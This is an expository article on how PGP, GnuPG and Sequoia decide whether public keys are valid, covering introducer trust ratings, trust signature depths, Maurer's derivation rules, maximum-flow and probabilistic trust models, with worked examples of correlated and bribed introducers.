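PGP and GnuPG discard the certification, which makes the result easier to predict but wastes some evidence. Chloe's key may well be genuine, yet her certification has no effect on whether the program treats Francis's key as valid. A more elaborate program could give the certification less weight instead, to reflect the doubt about whose key made it.

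Marginal validity has some use outside the calculation. PGP could check a message signature with a marginally valid key and display a warning with the result. If the user tried to encrypt to a key that wasn't fully valid, PGP asked them to confirm. If they did, it only displayed a warning the next time.

### Valid keys whose owners are not introducers

Bob's certification of Carol's key made it valid but didn't make her an introducer. The same applies to keys that become valid through other people's certifications, as Lukas Barth learned on the GnuPG users' mailing list in April 2008. He owned key A, had certified key B and trusted its owner fully. B's owner had certified C, and C's owner had certified D. In *Web of Trust*, David Shaw (2008), a GnuPG developer, explained how the program treats the four keys.

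| Key | Is it valid for Barth? | Can its certifications validate other keys? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, it is his own | Yes |
| B | Yes, he certified it | Yes, he trusts its owner fully |
| C | Yes, through B | No, he hasn't rated its owner |
| D | No | No |

Barth had wondered whether his full trust in B's owner would extend to C's owner. He thought this would be bad, because in his example B's owner trusted C's owner only marginally. He also disliked GnuPG's actual rule, because he would have to rate the owner of every key whose certifications he wanted to count. Shaw confirmed that he would have to, since C's owner might be signing "anything that comes along". B's owner could have passed on a rating of C's owner only by issuing a trust signature.

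The programmer Hal Finney (1994) had made a similar point about PGP. He thought people misunderstood the phrase "web of trust" when they imagined that any path of signed keys would let two strangers communicate securely. The user had to know at least one person who had signed the stranger's key, personally or by reputation. Knowing the signer is not enough under PGP's rules, as the sociopath's case shows.

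GnuPG's developers test the rule automatically. In a test by Damien Goutte-Gattat (2017), Alice has certified Bobby's key, Bobby has certified Carol's, David's and Frank's keys, and Carol, David and Frank have each certified Grace's. At first, Alice trusts only herself.

1. Bobby's key is fully valid. Carol's, David's and Frank's are not, because Bobby is unrated.
2. Alice trusts Bobby fully. Carol's, David's and Frank's keys become fully valid. Grace's now has certifications from three valid keys, but none of them counts.
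3. Alice trusts Carol and David marginally. Grace's key becomes marginally valid.
4. Alice trusts Frank marginally as well. Grace's key becomes fully valid.

Between the second and fourth steps, nobody certifies a key and Alice gets no new evidence about Grace's key. She only gives her opinion of how Carol, David and Frank each certify keys, and GnuPG needs all three opinions to treat Grace's key as valid.

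GnuPG's manual obscures this. It defines the marginal threshold as the number of marginally trusted users needed "to introduce a new key signer", which sounds as though three marginal introducers could appoint a fourth. Goutte-Gattat proposed a correction in 2015, and Daniel Kahn Gillmor (2015), in *[PATCH] doc*, suggested going further and defining both thresholds as the number of certifications that make a user ID fully valid. His definition matches the code, but the manual still has the older phrase.

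### Keys far above the threshold

Some keys have many more certifications than they need to be valid. If Bob fully trusts twenty people who have certified Alice's key, the point system with PGP's defaults gives it 40 points, though it needs only two. Callas called this supervalidity. PGP and GnuPG give no extra credit for it. GnuPG stops examining a key once all its user IDs are fully valid, so it doesn't count the remaining certifications.

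All twenty certifications are evidence about whose key it is, so they don't earn its owner any introducer trust. Twenty careful people could certify the sociopath's key, and Bob would still have no reason to accept a key that the sociopath had certified.

A higher grade of validity would be easier to justify, since twenty careful, independent checks make a mistake about the key's owner less likely. But it would have little effect on Bob's decision whether to encrypt to the key, because the threshold is supposed to mark the point at which he is willing to.

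Extra certifications can keep a key valid when some of them fail. *Internal Data Structures Used by PGP 2.2* recommends having several signatures on each key, so that the failure of one doesn't spread too far. A key that Bob accepts on exactly three marginal certifications stops being fully valid if he lowers the rating of any of the three introducers, and keys that depended on its owner's certifications may lose validity too. A key with ten marginal certifications can lose seven and remain fully valid. GnuPG shows both keys as fully valid, so Bob can't tell from the result which one would fail if he lost trust in a single introducer.

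He can add a safety margin by raising the thresholds, but the higher thresholds apply to every key. When Goutte-Gattat raises the number of full introducers needed from one to two in a test, Carol's, David's and Frank's keys all become marginally valid, because only Bobby has certified them. Only Alice's and Bobby's keys remain fully valid.

Evidence against a key cannot reduce its total either. Gillmor expects that another certification of the same name and key may fail to increase validity but should never lower it. In the same discussion, Simon Josefsson raised the case of certifications that attach different names to one key. Gillmor agreed that if two such names conflict, each should become less credible, but he knew of no web-of-trust program that accounts for this. GnuPG counts the support for each name separately, so both names can be fully valid at once.

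## Authorising someone to appoint further introducers

Carol may have certified a hundred keys that Bob now accepts. To use certifications made by the owners of those keys, he must rate each owner himself, because Carol's ratings of them are private. *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (Maurer, 1996) states this as a theorem about systems without recommendations, with PGP as the example. In such a system, Bob must either confirm a key directly or personally trust everyone in the chain between him and its owner.

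A few friends can manage with private ratings of introducers, but the Linux Foundation's *pgp web of trust delegated trust and keyservers* points out that this becomes difficult in large organisations, where people continually come and go. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and another 20 people who check and certify the employees' keys. Each employee has to rate all 20, which makes 20,000 ratings. Whenever one of the 20 leaves, all 1,000 employees have to rate the replacement.

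Each employee can issue a trust signature authorising Olga, the security officer, to appoint introducers. Olga then issues one to each of the 20 certifiers, for a total of 1,020 signatures. When a certifier leaves, Olga revokes one signature and issues another, and the employees' programs recalculate after downloading the changes.

### What a trust signature contains

A trust signature is a certification with two extra numbers, each from 0 to 255, stored in a subpacket, an optional field inside the signature. Wouters and colleagues write that the signer asserts that the key is "not only valid but also trustworthy" at a stated level. This level, called the trust depth, determines what the key's owner may do on the signer's behalf.

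| Trust depth | What the signer authorises the key's owner to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; this is an ordinary certification |
| 1 | Certify keys, as an introducer |
| 2 | Certify keys and appoint introducers, as a "meta-introducer" |
| n | Issue trust signatures of depth n − 1 |

The second number is the trust amount. Values below 120 mean partial trust and values of 120 or more mean complete trust. Wouters and colleagues recommend that programs write 60 for partial and 120 for complete, but programs must also be able to read the values in between.

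The signer can also limit the grant to keys whose user IDs match a pattern, such as email addresses at one company. The introducer can still certify anyone, but the signer's program ignores certifications of user IDs that don't match the pattern.

Unlike a private rating, a trust signature is normally distributed with the key, so Carol and everyone else can see that Bob has appointed her. He can keep the signature private by marking it as local. Even if he publishes it, her appointment counts only for Bob and for people who have authorised him, directly or through others, to appoint introducers for them.

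### Five people and a depth of 2

The standard leaves a gap here. It states that a signer with depth 2 may issue trust signatures of depth 1, but it doesn't tell programs what to do if that signer issues one of depth 2 anyway. Walfield (2022), in *OpenPGP Web of Trust*, a now-expired draft describing the rules that Sequoia follows, fills the gap by capping the depth. The program accepts the certification but reduces its depth to what the signer had the authority to grant:

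depth accepted = the smaller of (depth claimed) and (signer's accepted depth − 1).

If the signer's accepted depth is 0, the program ignores the certification altogether.

In Walfield's example, Alice certifies Bob's key, Bob certifies Carol's, Carol certifies Dave's and Dave certifies Ed's. Each certification specifies a depth of 2 and an amount of 120.

| Person | Depth claimed | Depth Alice accepts | Is the key valid for Alice? | May certify keys for her? | May appoint introducers for her? |
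|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carol | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dave | 2 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Ed | 2 | None | No | No | No |

Alice allowed Bob to appoint introducers, but not to let them appoint others. She therefore accepts Carol as an introducer but ignores Bob's attempt to let Carol appoint more. Carol can validate Dave's key for Alice but can't make Dave an introducer. Only Dave has certified Ed's key, so it isn't valid for Alice, even though every signature in the chain from Alice to Ed verifies.

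Bob's program reaches a different result from the same certifications. He granted Carol a depth of 2 himself, so he accepts Dave at depth 1, and Dave's certification makes Ed's key valid for him. Ed's key would also be valid for Alice if she raised Bob's depth to 3.

A depth is only an upper limit. If Bob had given Carol an ordinary certification, Carol's key would be valid for Alice, but Dave's would not, no matter how much authority Alice had given Bob.

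People count depth in different ways. Alice's grant of depth 2 allows a path of three certifications, from Alice to Bob to Carol to Dave, but someone who leaves out Alice's own certification of Bob's key will count two. Zimmermann and Callas also count differently in their example of a meta-introducer, so it is safer to check what each person in an example may do than to copy the number. A trust depth applies to one grant, unlike the depth limits in PGP and GnuPG, which apply to every path.

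### Trust signatures in GnuPG

GnuPG has a "classic" trust model, which follows PGP 2.x and relies on the user's own ratings, and a "pgp" model, which adds the trust signatures of PGP 5.x and later. Yamane, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking OpenPGP PKI and OpenPGP Public Keyserver*, report that GnuPG first supported trust signatures in its calculations in a development version of December 2002. The pgp model later became the default. Frings (2005), in *Trust model*, quoted the manual's one-sentence descriptions of the two models to the GnuPG mailing list and asked how the models differed.

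The `tsign` command makes a trust signature. According to the mailing-list reply *How to change trust model*, it works like the ordinary signing command, except that the user answers a few more questions, starting with how far they trust the key's owner to verify other people's keys. The reply describes the result as a regular signature combined with an ownertrust rating.

Daniel Kahn Gillmor asked how private ratings fitted into the PGP model. He had assumed that a rating would act like a trust signature of unlimited depth, but GnuPG appeared to treat it like a local trust signature of depth 1. In reply, Shaw first pointed out that an ordinary certification is equivalent to a trust signature of depth 0. The difference in depth matters because unlimited depth would have let anyone who was rated favourably appoint further introducers. Someone who rated Carol as a careful certifier would unknowingly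 have accepted the introducers she chose, and any they chose in turn.

In *GNUPG trust-signatures test output*, the user johnlane (2017) tested different trust signature depths in GnuPG 2.1.17. An introducer had certified Alice's key and given Blake a trust signature of depth 1, and Blake had certified Chloe's and David's keys. The user then signed the introducer's key in three ways and checked which keys became valid.

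| Tester's signature on the introducer's key | Fully valid keys besides the tester's own |
|---|---|
| Ordinary certification | Introducer |
| Trust signature, depth 1 | Introducer, Alice, Blake |
| Trust signature, depth 2 | Introducer, Alice, Blake, Chloe, David |

The introducer had appointed Blake before the first row of the test, but the appointment had no effect until the third row, when the tester authorised the introducer to make it. Nobody issued a new certification of Chloe's or David's key between those rows.

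Limits on user IDs gave less predictable results. When the tester restricted the introducer to addresses at example.org, Blake's key lost its validity even though his address was at that domain. The tester had expected the key to stay valid, and the output doesn't show whether the fault was in GnuPG or in how the tester entered the limit.

Such surprises are hard to resolve because nobody has written down the intended behaviour in full. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Documentation of trust model* explained that the OpenPGP standards provide tools such as trust signatures and leave developers to decide how each program uses them. Walfield complains that PGP and GnuPG follow different, undocumented rules, though he considers Sequoia largely compatible with both in practice.

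### Maurer's rules

Maurer, a cryptographer at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, set out rules for this kind of reasoning that don't depend on any program. He used four kinds of statement, here with A for Alice:

- **Aut(A, X):** Alice believes that her copy of X's public key is authentic, which corresponds to validity in PGP.
- **Trust(A, X, 1):** Alice trusts X to certify keys. At a higher level i, she trusts X to issue recommendations of level i − 1.
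- **Cert(X, Y):** Alice holds a certification of Y's key that appears to come from X.
- **Rec(X, Y, i):** Alice holds a recommendation of Y at level i that appears to come from X.

The symbol ⊢ means that Alice may derive the statement on the right from those on the left. There are two rules:

```
1.  Aut(A,X), Trust(A,X,1),   Cert(X,Y)   ⊢  Aut(A,Y)
2.  Aut(A,X), Trust(A,X,i+1), Rec(X,Y,i)  ⊢  Trust(A,Y,i)     for i ≥ 1
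```

The first rule allows Alice to accept a key as authentic if X has certified it, she has X's authentic key, and she trusts X to certify. The second allows her to trust Y at the level X recommends if she has X's authentic key and trusts X at one level above that. Maurer also assumes that trust at a higher level includes trust at all lower levels.

Suppose Alice has X's authentic key and trusts X at level 2. X has certified Y's key and recommended Y at level 1, and Y has certified Bob's key. Alice can reach Bob's key in three steps:

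```
Aut(A,X), Trust(A,X,1), Cert(X,Y)   ⊢  Aut(A,Y)
Aut(A,X), Trust(A,X,2), Rec(X,Y,1)  ⊢  Trust(A,Y,1)
Aut(A,Y), Trust(A,Y,1), Cert(Y,B)   ⊢  Aut(A,B)
```

The middle step needs both Alice's level-2 trust in X, which authorises X to recommend introducers, and X's recommendation of Y, so trust is transitive only when both are present. If Alice trusts X only at level 1, or trusts X at level 2 but X has only certified Y's key, she learns that the key belongs to Y but can't use Y's certifications. Trust also drops a level at each step, so it runs out after a fixed number of steps. In these terms, Zimmermann's trust in his gullible friend stopped at level 1.

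Maurer's rules also block a circular argument. Suppose Alice has X's authentic key but doesn't trust X, and trusts Y at level 2 but hasn't confirmed Y's key. She finds a recommendation of X in Y's name and a certification of Y's key by X. She can't use the recommendation until she has Y's authentic key, and she can't accept that key on X's word until she has a reason to trust X, so neither rule applies and she can derive nothing. This protects her from a dishonest X, who could have generated a false key in Y's name, certified it and used it to recommend himself without Y's knowledge.

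### Appointing an introducer without certifying a name

Certifications and recommendations are separate statements in Maurer's model. X must have an authentic copy of Y's key to certify it, but can recommend Y without having seen the key. An OpenPGP trust signature on a user ID combines both statements.

Users disagree about whether that is a good idea. In *I'd like to see an article on Sequoia's variant of the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN.net, the commenter farnz (2024) wanted to give an official at his bank authority over addresses at the bank without asserting that a particular key was the official's. The authority would take effect if other people's certifications showed that the key was the official's. He objected that a trust signature would make him vouch for an identity he hadn't checked, and thought Sequoia's command `sq pki link authorize` avoided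 this.

Another commenter, gouttegd, tested the command and found that it also marks the key as valid. He explained that it makes a local trust signature with a special key that Sequoia keeps to record the user's decisions. The separate `vouch` command, which makes signatures for other people to use, also covers a name. In the example in Sequoia PGP's *Certify and authorize certificates*, the program reports that it is certifying Bob's email address while it authorises him as an introducer.

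Walfield's draft lets a signer make the two statements separately. It defines a delegation as a signature on the key alone, with no user ID. If the delegation's depth is above zero, the key's owner becomes an introducer, but the signer makes no claim about the owner's name. The OpenPGP format allows for such signatures. Wouters and colleagues describe a "direct key signature", which people other than the key's owner may use for statements about the key itself rather than its link with a name. According to Walfield, however, the previous OpenPGP standard didn't specify what a trust signature means when it is attached to another person's key in this way.

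Delegation is useful when a user trusts someone to check keys but can't vouch for their full name. For example, an activist may have worked for years with a colleague she knows only by a nickname. She has seen that he checks other people's keys carefully, and she can meet him to compare fingerprints, but she can't honestly certify the full name on his key. A delegation would let her use his certifications without certifying that name. She must still compare fingerprints first, because a key she had merely downloaded could belong to an attacker, who would then become her introducer.

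A delegation takes effect immediately, but farnz wanted the authority to wait until somebody else had validated the key. GnuPG's private ratings already wait like this, as Bob's rating of Hugo did, but they can't be limited to particular user IDs, and farnz needed to restrict the official's authority to the bank's addresses.

### Reach and power

Delegating the choice of introducers saves the employees in the illustration almost 19,000 decisions, but it also makes them depend on Olga. The added risk of giving her a depth of 2 instead of 1 depends on what might go wrong.

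If Olga is dishonest, or a thief copies her private key, the extra depth adds fairly little risk. A fully trusted introducer of depth 1 can already certify any number of false keys, and every employee's program will accept them. With depth 2, the culprit could also appoint accomplices to certify false keys, which might make the deception harder to trace.

Honest mistakes are different. At depth 1, the employees depend on how carefully Olga checks keys. At depth 2, they also depend on how carefully 20 other people check them and on how well Olga judges those people. She may compare every digit of a fingerprint and still appoint a department head because of his seniority. The employees may never have met him or noticed that he can now validate keys for them. At depth 3, they would depend on Olga's judgement of other people's judgement, and would have even less evidence of how good it is.

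Maurer wrote that trust "fades out very quickly" along a path of recommendations, and expected a reasonable system to use only a few levels. Sequoia's developers are similarly cautious, and their manual page warns that an introducer "has a lot of power" and lists ways to limit it (ManKier, *sq-pki-vouch-authorize*). Sequoia's handbook gives a default depth of 1, and users must explicitly ask for an introducer with no restrictions on user IDs (Arch Linux, *sq pki vouch authorize*).

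Depth limits also have a weakness that software can't fix. In Walfield's example, Alice's program rejects Ed's key because Dave isn't an introducer for her. But if Carol accepts Dave's word and certifies Ed's key herself, Alice's program will treat the key as valid, because Carol is an introducer for Alice. Alice is then relying on Dave's judgement, although the certification is Carol's. Maurer advised people not to certify keys that they had accepted only by applying his rules, because others might then rely on evidence that their own policies would have excluded. An introducer should certify only keys she has checked herself, and Alice has to trust Carol to do so.

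A signer can reduce the risk by giving a trust signature an expiry date, so that the authority lapses unless she renews it. She can normally revoke the signature too. The standard also lets her make a signature irrevocable for the life of her key, but that would be unwise for one that lets someone else appoint introducers.

A depth of 1 is enough when Alice wants to use Carol's checks of other people's keys. A depth of 2 makes sense for someone like Olga, if her job includes choosing and supervising certifiers and the employees have some evidence that she does it well. They would need to know how she selects the 20, whether she inspects their work and how quickly she removes a careless one, because her skill at checking keys doesn't show how well she chooses and supervises others.

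## What several partly trusted introducers are worth

Suppose Bob trusts Carol, Dave and Fran only marginally, and all three have certified a key in Alice's name. By default, GnuPG treats the key as fully valid, just as it would if one fully trusted introducer had certified it. The rule assumes that three people of doubtful reliability are together about as good as one reliable person. Whether that is true depends on how likely they are to make the same mistake.

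### Independent and shared mistakes

The figures in this example are illustrative. Mallory shows a false key in Alice's name to all three introducers, and each has a probability of 0.1 of certifying it. If their mistakes are independent, so that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely, the probability that all three certify the key is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now add a 2 per cent chance of a single cause that deceives all three. Mallory may, for instance, have a forged passport good enough to pass any inspection they would make. In the other 98 per cent of cases, they make mistakes independently as before. The probability becomes

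0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 0.021.

Bob's program is now 21 times as likely to accept the false key. Almost all of the risk comes from the passport, so more introducers would hardly help. With ten introducers, the chance that all make independent mistakes falls to one in ten billion, but the total chance of accepting the false key is still about 0.02.

The passport also raises each introducer's own probability of certifying the key from 0.1 to 0.118, but this small rise does not explain the difference. If Bob reduces the independent risk to keep each introducer's total at 0.1, the probability that all three certify the key is about 0.0205.

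If their mistakes are independent, the three marginal introducers are as good as one person who would certify one false key in a thousand. With the forged passport, they are only as good as someone who would certify one in 48, and Bob might not give such a person full trust. He can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, because the signatures look the same whether the introducers checked Alice's identity separately or all relied on the same passport.

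### One person with several keys

PGP can count one person as two introducers. Reiter and Stubblebine found an example on Zimmermann's own key, which they describe in *Method for providing authentication assurance in a key-binding system*, a patent that reviews earlier ways of measuring confidence in keys. Jeffrey Schiller had certified Zimmermann's key with two different keys. If a user told PGP that Schiller was a marginal introducer, the program would give both his keys that rating. PGP required two marginal certifications by default, so it would accept Zimmermann's key even though only one marginally trusted person had vouched for it.

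In *How to find and verify a trust path?*, Jägenstedt (2013) wanted to use GnuPG to ensure that an attacker would have to deceive n people. He proposed giving marginal trust to every key in the world on a temporary keyring and setting the marginal threshold to n. Gillmor replied that "one key ≠ one person". Anyone can generate n keys, certify a false key with each, and meet the threshold alone.

Counting owners instead of keys would solve this if software could tell who the owners were, but Reiter and Stubblebine knew of no foolproof way to automate that. Two keys with different email addresses may belong to one person, or to different people who act alike, such as close friends.

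### Trust amounts as capacities

Sequoia combines certifications in a different way from GnuPG. Walfield describes its web of trust as a flow network, which resembles a system of pipes. Each certification is a pipe, and its trust amount is the pipe's capacity. An ordinary certification has a capacity of 120 unless the signer states another amount, and the program reduces anything higher to 120. It then applies these rules:

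- A path from the user to a key is worth the smallest amount on it.
- Several paths together are worth their maximum flow, the most that could pass through the network at once without exceeding the capacity of any link.
- A total of at least 120 makes a key fully authenticated, Sequoia's term for fully valid. A total from 1 to 119 makes it partially authenticated.

If Bob trusts Carol at 60 and she certifies Alice's key at 120, the path from Bob to Alice's key is worth 60. If he also trusts Dave at 60 and Dave has certified the key, the total is 120. Two partly trusted introducers are therefore enough at the conventional amount of 60. Bob can require three by giving each of them 40. He can also give Carol 80 and Dave 40 if he thinks she is twice as reliable. He can't express that difference with GnuPG's marginal grade.

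Under the smallest-amount rule, a path's length alone does not reduce trust. Richters and Peixoto (2018), in *Trust transitivity in social networks*, instead treat trust as a probability and multiply the values along a path. Five links of 0.9 then give about 0.59, whereas the smallest-amount rule gives 0.9. Multiplication accounts for the chance of error at each link, but it makes trust fade quickly. In their model of very large, sparse networks, average trust between two randomly chosen people vanishes unless some links carry complete trust.

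### A network with one shared link

In this illustration, Bob trusts Olga at 60 and allows her to appoint introducers. She appoints Carol and Dave, and both certify Alice's key. Bob hasn't authorised Carol or Dave himself. The links have these amounts:

```
Bob   → Olga     60   (depth 2)
Olga  → Carol   120   (depth 1)
Olga  → Dave    120   (depth 1)
Carol → Alice   120
Dave  → Alice   120
```

A standard way to calculate the maximum flow, the Ford–Fulkerson method, is to find a path, subtract what it carries and search again:

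1. The path from Bob through Olga and Carol to Alice has amounts of 60, 120 and 120. It can carry 60.
2. Subtracting 60 from each link on this path leaves nothing between Bob and Olga. The link from Olga to Carol and the one from Carol to Alice each have 60 left.
3. The path through Dave also needs the link between Bob and Olga, which is already full. No usable path remains, so the maximum flow is 60.

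Alice's key is only partially authenticated. A program that only counted signatures would find two introducers, each at the end of a path worth 60, and add the two values to get 120. That total would count Bob's limited trust in Olga twice. If he was wrong about her, he has no good reason to rely on either Carol or Dave.

The table compares this network with some alternatives.

| Who certified Alice's key | Certifications | Sum of separate paths | Maximum flow |
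|---|---|---|---|
| Carol and Dave, both appointed by Olga | 2 | 120 | 60 |
| Twenty introducers appointed by Olga | 20 | 1,200 | 60 |
| Carol, appointed by Olga, and Fran, whom Bob trusts directly at 60 | 2 | 120 | 120 |
| Carol and Dave, both of whom Bob trusts directly at 60 | 2 | 120 | 120 |

Olga's other appointees add nothing because the maximum flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut, which is the set of links with the lowest total capacity whose removal would separate Bob from Alice's key. Here that set is the single link between Bob and Olga, so an attacker who controls Olga can appoint any number of accomplices without raising the total above 60.

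The calculation reveals a shared link only if that link is narrow. Suppose Bob trusts Olga and Hugo at 60 each, both appoint Carol at 120, and only Carol has certified Alice's key. The two recommendations make Carol a full introducer, and the flow to Alice's key is 120. Bob's program accepts the key although only one person checked it. This follows the rule that one full introducer is enough, but it also means that a thief who steals Carol's private key could get a false key for Alice accepted without anyone else's help.

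Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, studied such weaknesses by asking how many keys an attacker would have to control. If each key has d certifiers, no calculation based only on the network can protect against an attacker who controls d well-chosen keys. Such an attacker can take over all the certifiers of one widely accepted key and give a forged key the same support. Levien and Aiken designed a flow calculation that stops almost any attack on fewer than d keys. Their calculation limits the flow through each key, whereas Sequoia limits the flow through each certification, so their result does not cover the case in which everything depends on Carol.

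They also distinguished between stealing an introducer's key and tricking her into appointing an untrustworthy introducer. They estimated that if every key had ten certifiers, an attacker would need to steal ten keys or trick the owners of about 50. But in the PGP key database at the time, about 35 per cent of the keys in the well-connected core had only one certifier. Users had to reject those keys or accept that an attacker could deceive them by stealing a single key.

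### What the network leaves out

In the last row of the table, Bob trusts Carol and Dave directly, so their paths share no link. Even if both relied on the same forged passport, the flow to the false key is still 120, because the passport is not in the network and no calculation on the network can account for it.

Walfield's draft assumes that certifications from different keys are independent, but he gives two cases in which they aren't. In one, an introducer creates a key with newer algorithms but keeps his old key for correspondents with older software. If a user trusts both keys at 60, anything the introducer certifies with both is fully authenticated, though the user meant to trust him only partially.

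In Walfield's other case, two certificate authorities work like Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically. Each sends a challenge to the email address on a key and certifies the key if it gets the right response. Anyone who controls Alice's mailbox can pass both checks. Walfield thinks it still makes sense to combine the certifications if different organisations run the authorities, but that their amounts probably shouldn't simply be added. A second authority gives some protection if one of them is corrupt, but none if someone has taken over the mailbox.

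He suggests that signers record how they checked a key in machine-readable form. A program could then limit the total it accepts from any one method. If Bob's program allowed at most 60 from email challenges, he would need another kind of check too. Such labels would be less useful against the forged passport. Carol and Dave could both truthfully record that they had inspected a passport, and Bob still wouldn't know it was the same one. Asking several AI models the same question raises a similar problem if they tend to make the same errors.

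### The introducer who lies when it pays

Walfield describes the amount as a quantity of evidence rather than a probability, so an amount of 60 out of 120 does not mean a probability of 0.5. His reasons are that people are not good at reasoning about probability, and that probabilities are hard to reconcile with an adversary who makes no mistakes but lies when it benefits him.

If Dave has certified 1,000 keys correctly, Bob might estimate that Dave is wrong less than one time in a thousand. But that record covers only keys that nobody paid Dave to falsify, so the estimate doesn't apply once Mallory offers him money. Dave may even have built up the record to make a later lie more valuable.

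Bribery also undermines the multiplication in the opening example. Carol's careless mistakes may have nothing to do with Dave's. But if Alice's letters are valuable enough for Mallory to bribe Dave, Mallory has the same reason to bribe Carol and Fran. Their lies would then have a common cause, and Mallory's motive is strongest for the keys that matter most.

Someone who favours probabilities could reasonably reply that Bob can treat them as degrees of belief instead of deriving them from past records, and lower them when somebody has a lot to gain from a false certification. But Bob would then need a separate number for each introducer and each key, and an estimate of how likely the introducers are to lie together.

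Sequoia adds Dave's 60 to Carol's 60 even if Mallory has bribed them, so calling the sum evidence does not protect Bob from bribery either. But he can interpret the flow without predicting anyone's behaviour. If he trusts nobody above 60 and nobody holds two of the keys he trusts, a single introducer cannot fully authenticate a false key for him, no matter when that person lies. A probability of one in a thousand gives him no such guarantee, because a patient liar can make the estimate wrong.

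However, nobody can test whether 60 was the right amount, because an amount of evidence doesn't predict how often introducers will be wrong. By contrast, if introducers rated at 0.9 turned out to be wrong half the time, Bob would know that he had rated them too highly, at least for honest mistakes.

A single probability also leaves out how much the person knows. Josang argues that probabilities cannot represent ignorance and uncertainty, which are part of human trust. Agrawal and Jutla explain in *Utility Sampling for Trust Metrics in PKI* that a value of one half could mean either that Bob knows nothing about Dave or that he has detailed evidence that Dave is reliable half the time. They propose giving each certification both a probability and a measure of how much experience supports that probability.

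### The case for probabilities

Jonczy, Wüthrich and Haenni, in *A Probabilistic Trust Model for GnuPG*, argue that PGP's few grades of trust are too crude and that probabilities would give more sensible results. They define an introducer's trust value as the probability that the introducer is reliable, from 0 for no trust to 1 for complete trust, but leave open whether this is a frequency or a degree of belief. A key's validity is the probability that at least one path of reliable introducers leads from the user to the key, assuming that introducers fail independently.

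In their example, A wants to validate K's key. A has certified the keys of B and C. B has certified F's and G's keys, C has certified G's, and F and G have both certified K's. A's trust values are 0.1 for B, 0.6 for C, 0.5 for F and 0.9 for G. There are three useful paths, and the probability that everyone on a path is reliable is the product of their trust values:

- B and F: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- B and G: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
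- C and G: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

These add up to 0.68, but the sum counts some cases more than once. If B, C and G are all reliable, for instance, two of the paths work at the same time. Jonczy and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the probability that each pair of paths works and adding back the probability that all three do:

0.68 − 0.045 − 0.027 − 0.054 + 0.027 = 0.581.

One can check the result by considering separately the cases where G is reliable and where it is not. If G is reliable, which has a probability of 0.9, A also needs at least one of B and C to be reliable, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. If G is unreliable, only the path through B and F remains, with a probability of 0.05. The total is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.581.

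The result is the probability that A's evidence is sound, which isn't quite the probability that the key is K's, because a key with poor support may still be genuine. Whether A's program accepts the key depends on a threshold A chooses. With the default of 0.5, the program would accept K's key, but in the demonstration Jonczy and colleagues set the threshold to 0.6, and the program rejected it.

PGP would reject K's key at its default settings. A trusts C marginally and B not at all, so G's key is only marginally valid. PGP therefore ignores G's certification of K's key, even though A trusts G fully. In the probabilistic model, that certification still counts, but for less because G's key is in doubt.

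#### Does the order of introducers matter?

Jonczy and colleagues use a pair of networks as their main evidence that PGP's rules are unreasonable. In one, two separate chains lead from A to the target, each through a fully trusted introducer and then a marginally trusted one. PGP accepts the target's key because both marginal introducers have valid keys and two marginal certifications are enough.

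In the other network, each chain passes through the marginally trusted introducer before the fully trusted one. Each fully trusted introducer's key has only one marginal certification, which is not enough to make it valid. PGP therefore ignores everything these introducers certify and rejects the target's key, even with hundreds of such chains.

If the two links in each chain have trust values of 0.9 and 0.5, each chain has a probability of 0.45 in either order. Two chains give 1 − 0.55² = 0.70, and ten give more than 0.99. Sequoia's flow doesn't depend on the order either. If the links carry 120 and 60, each chain carries 60, and two chains are enough.

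In *A Probabilistic Trust Model for GnuPG (2006)*, a discussion on the GnuPG developers' mailing list, Cole (2012) did not find PGP's result counter-intuitive and saw no compelling reason to adopt the new model. PGP's rule is easier to defend if the introducers' mistakes may have a common cause. If a hundred chains fail independently, together they are almost conclusive evidence for the target's key. But if Mallory used one trick to make all hundred marginal introducers certify false keys in the names of trusted people, the number of chains gives no protection. Even so, PGP's rule is crude, because it rejects the hundred chains whether or not they fail independently.

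#### Shared introducers and hidden ones

The probabilistic model can account for an introducer on whom several paths depend. Suppose Bob rates Olga at 0.5 and Carol and Dave at 0.9, and Carol and Dave have both certified Alice's key. If Bob has validated Carol's and Dave's keys himself, the validity of Alice's key is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. If he has only Olga's certifications of their keys, it is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. All the paths fail if Olga is unreliable, so the validity cannot exceed Bob's trust in her. The same limit applies when every path depends on Carol, a case that Sequoia's flow misses.

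Jonczy and colleagues also criticise PGP for "invisible dependencies", such as one person controlling several keys, but their own model does not remove them. If Bob unknowingly assigns a trust value of 0.5 to each of two keys that belong to the same person, the model gives a key certified with both a validity of 0.75, when 0.5 would be right. For the three introducers in the opening example, each reliable with probability 0.9, the model gives a validity of 0.999, but the forged passport reduces the true figure to about 0.979.

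Jonczy and colleagues built a prototype by modifying GnuPG 1.4.5, and Wüthrich and Jonczy presented it at the 23rd Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference. GnuPG never adopted it. In 2012, when asked why, Hansen replied that nobody had bothered to implement it. He also doubted the quality of the paper and thought the change would break the OpenPGP standard. Cole disagreed about the standard, because it already allows finely graded trust amounts, but he thought 120 levels of introducer had very little value.

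His doubt is reasonable if Bob can't tell whether Carol deserves 0.6 or 0.7. The prototype accepted trust values with up to six decimal places, but few people could justify using even two.

### Judging the three approaches

Reiter and Stubblebine proposed principles for judging methods that measure confidence in keys in *Authentication Metric Analysis and Design* (1999), and assessed PGP, Maurer's probabilities and other early methods. They were concerned that additional paths might not make a key more trustworthy if the paths intersect, the certificates are ambiguous or the keys depend on one another. The table applies several of their principles to GnuPG's counting and the two later approaches.

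| Principle | Counting in GnuPG | Flow in Sequoia | Jonczy and colleagues' probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs should have a clear meaning | Partly: each grade has a verbal definition | Partly: an amount expresses conviction but has no unit | Mostly: the probability that an introducer is reliable |
| The method should use all relevant information | No: it ignores certifications from marginally valid keys | Mostly: it uses amounts, depths and shared links | Partly: it uses finer ratings but no trust signatures |
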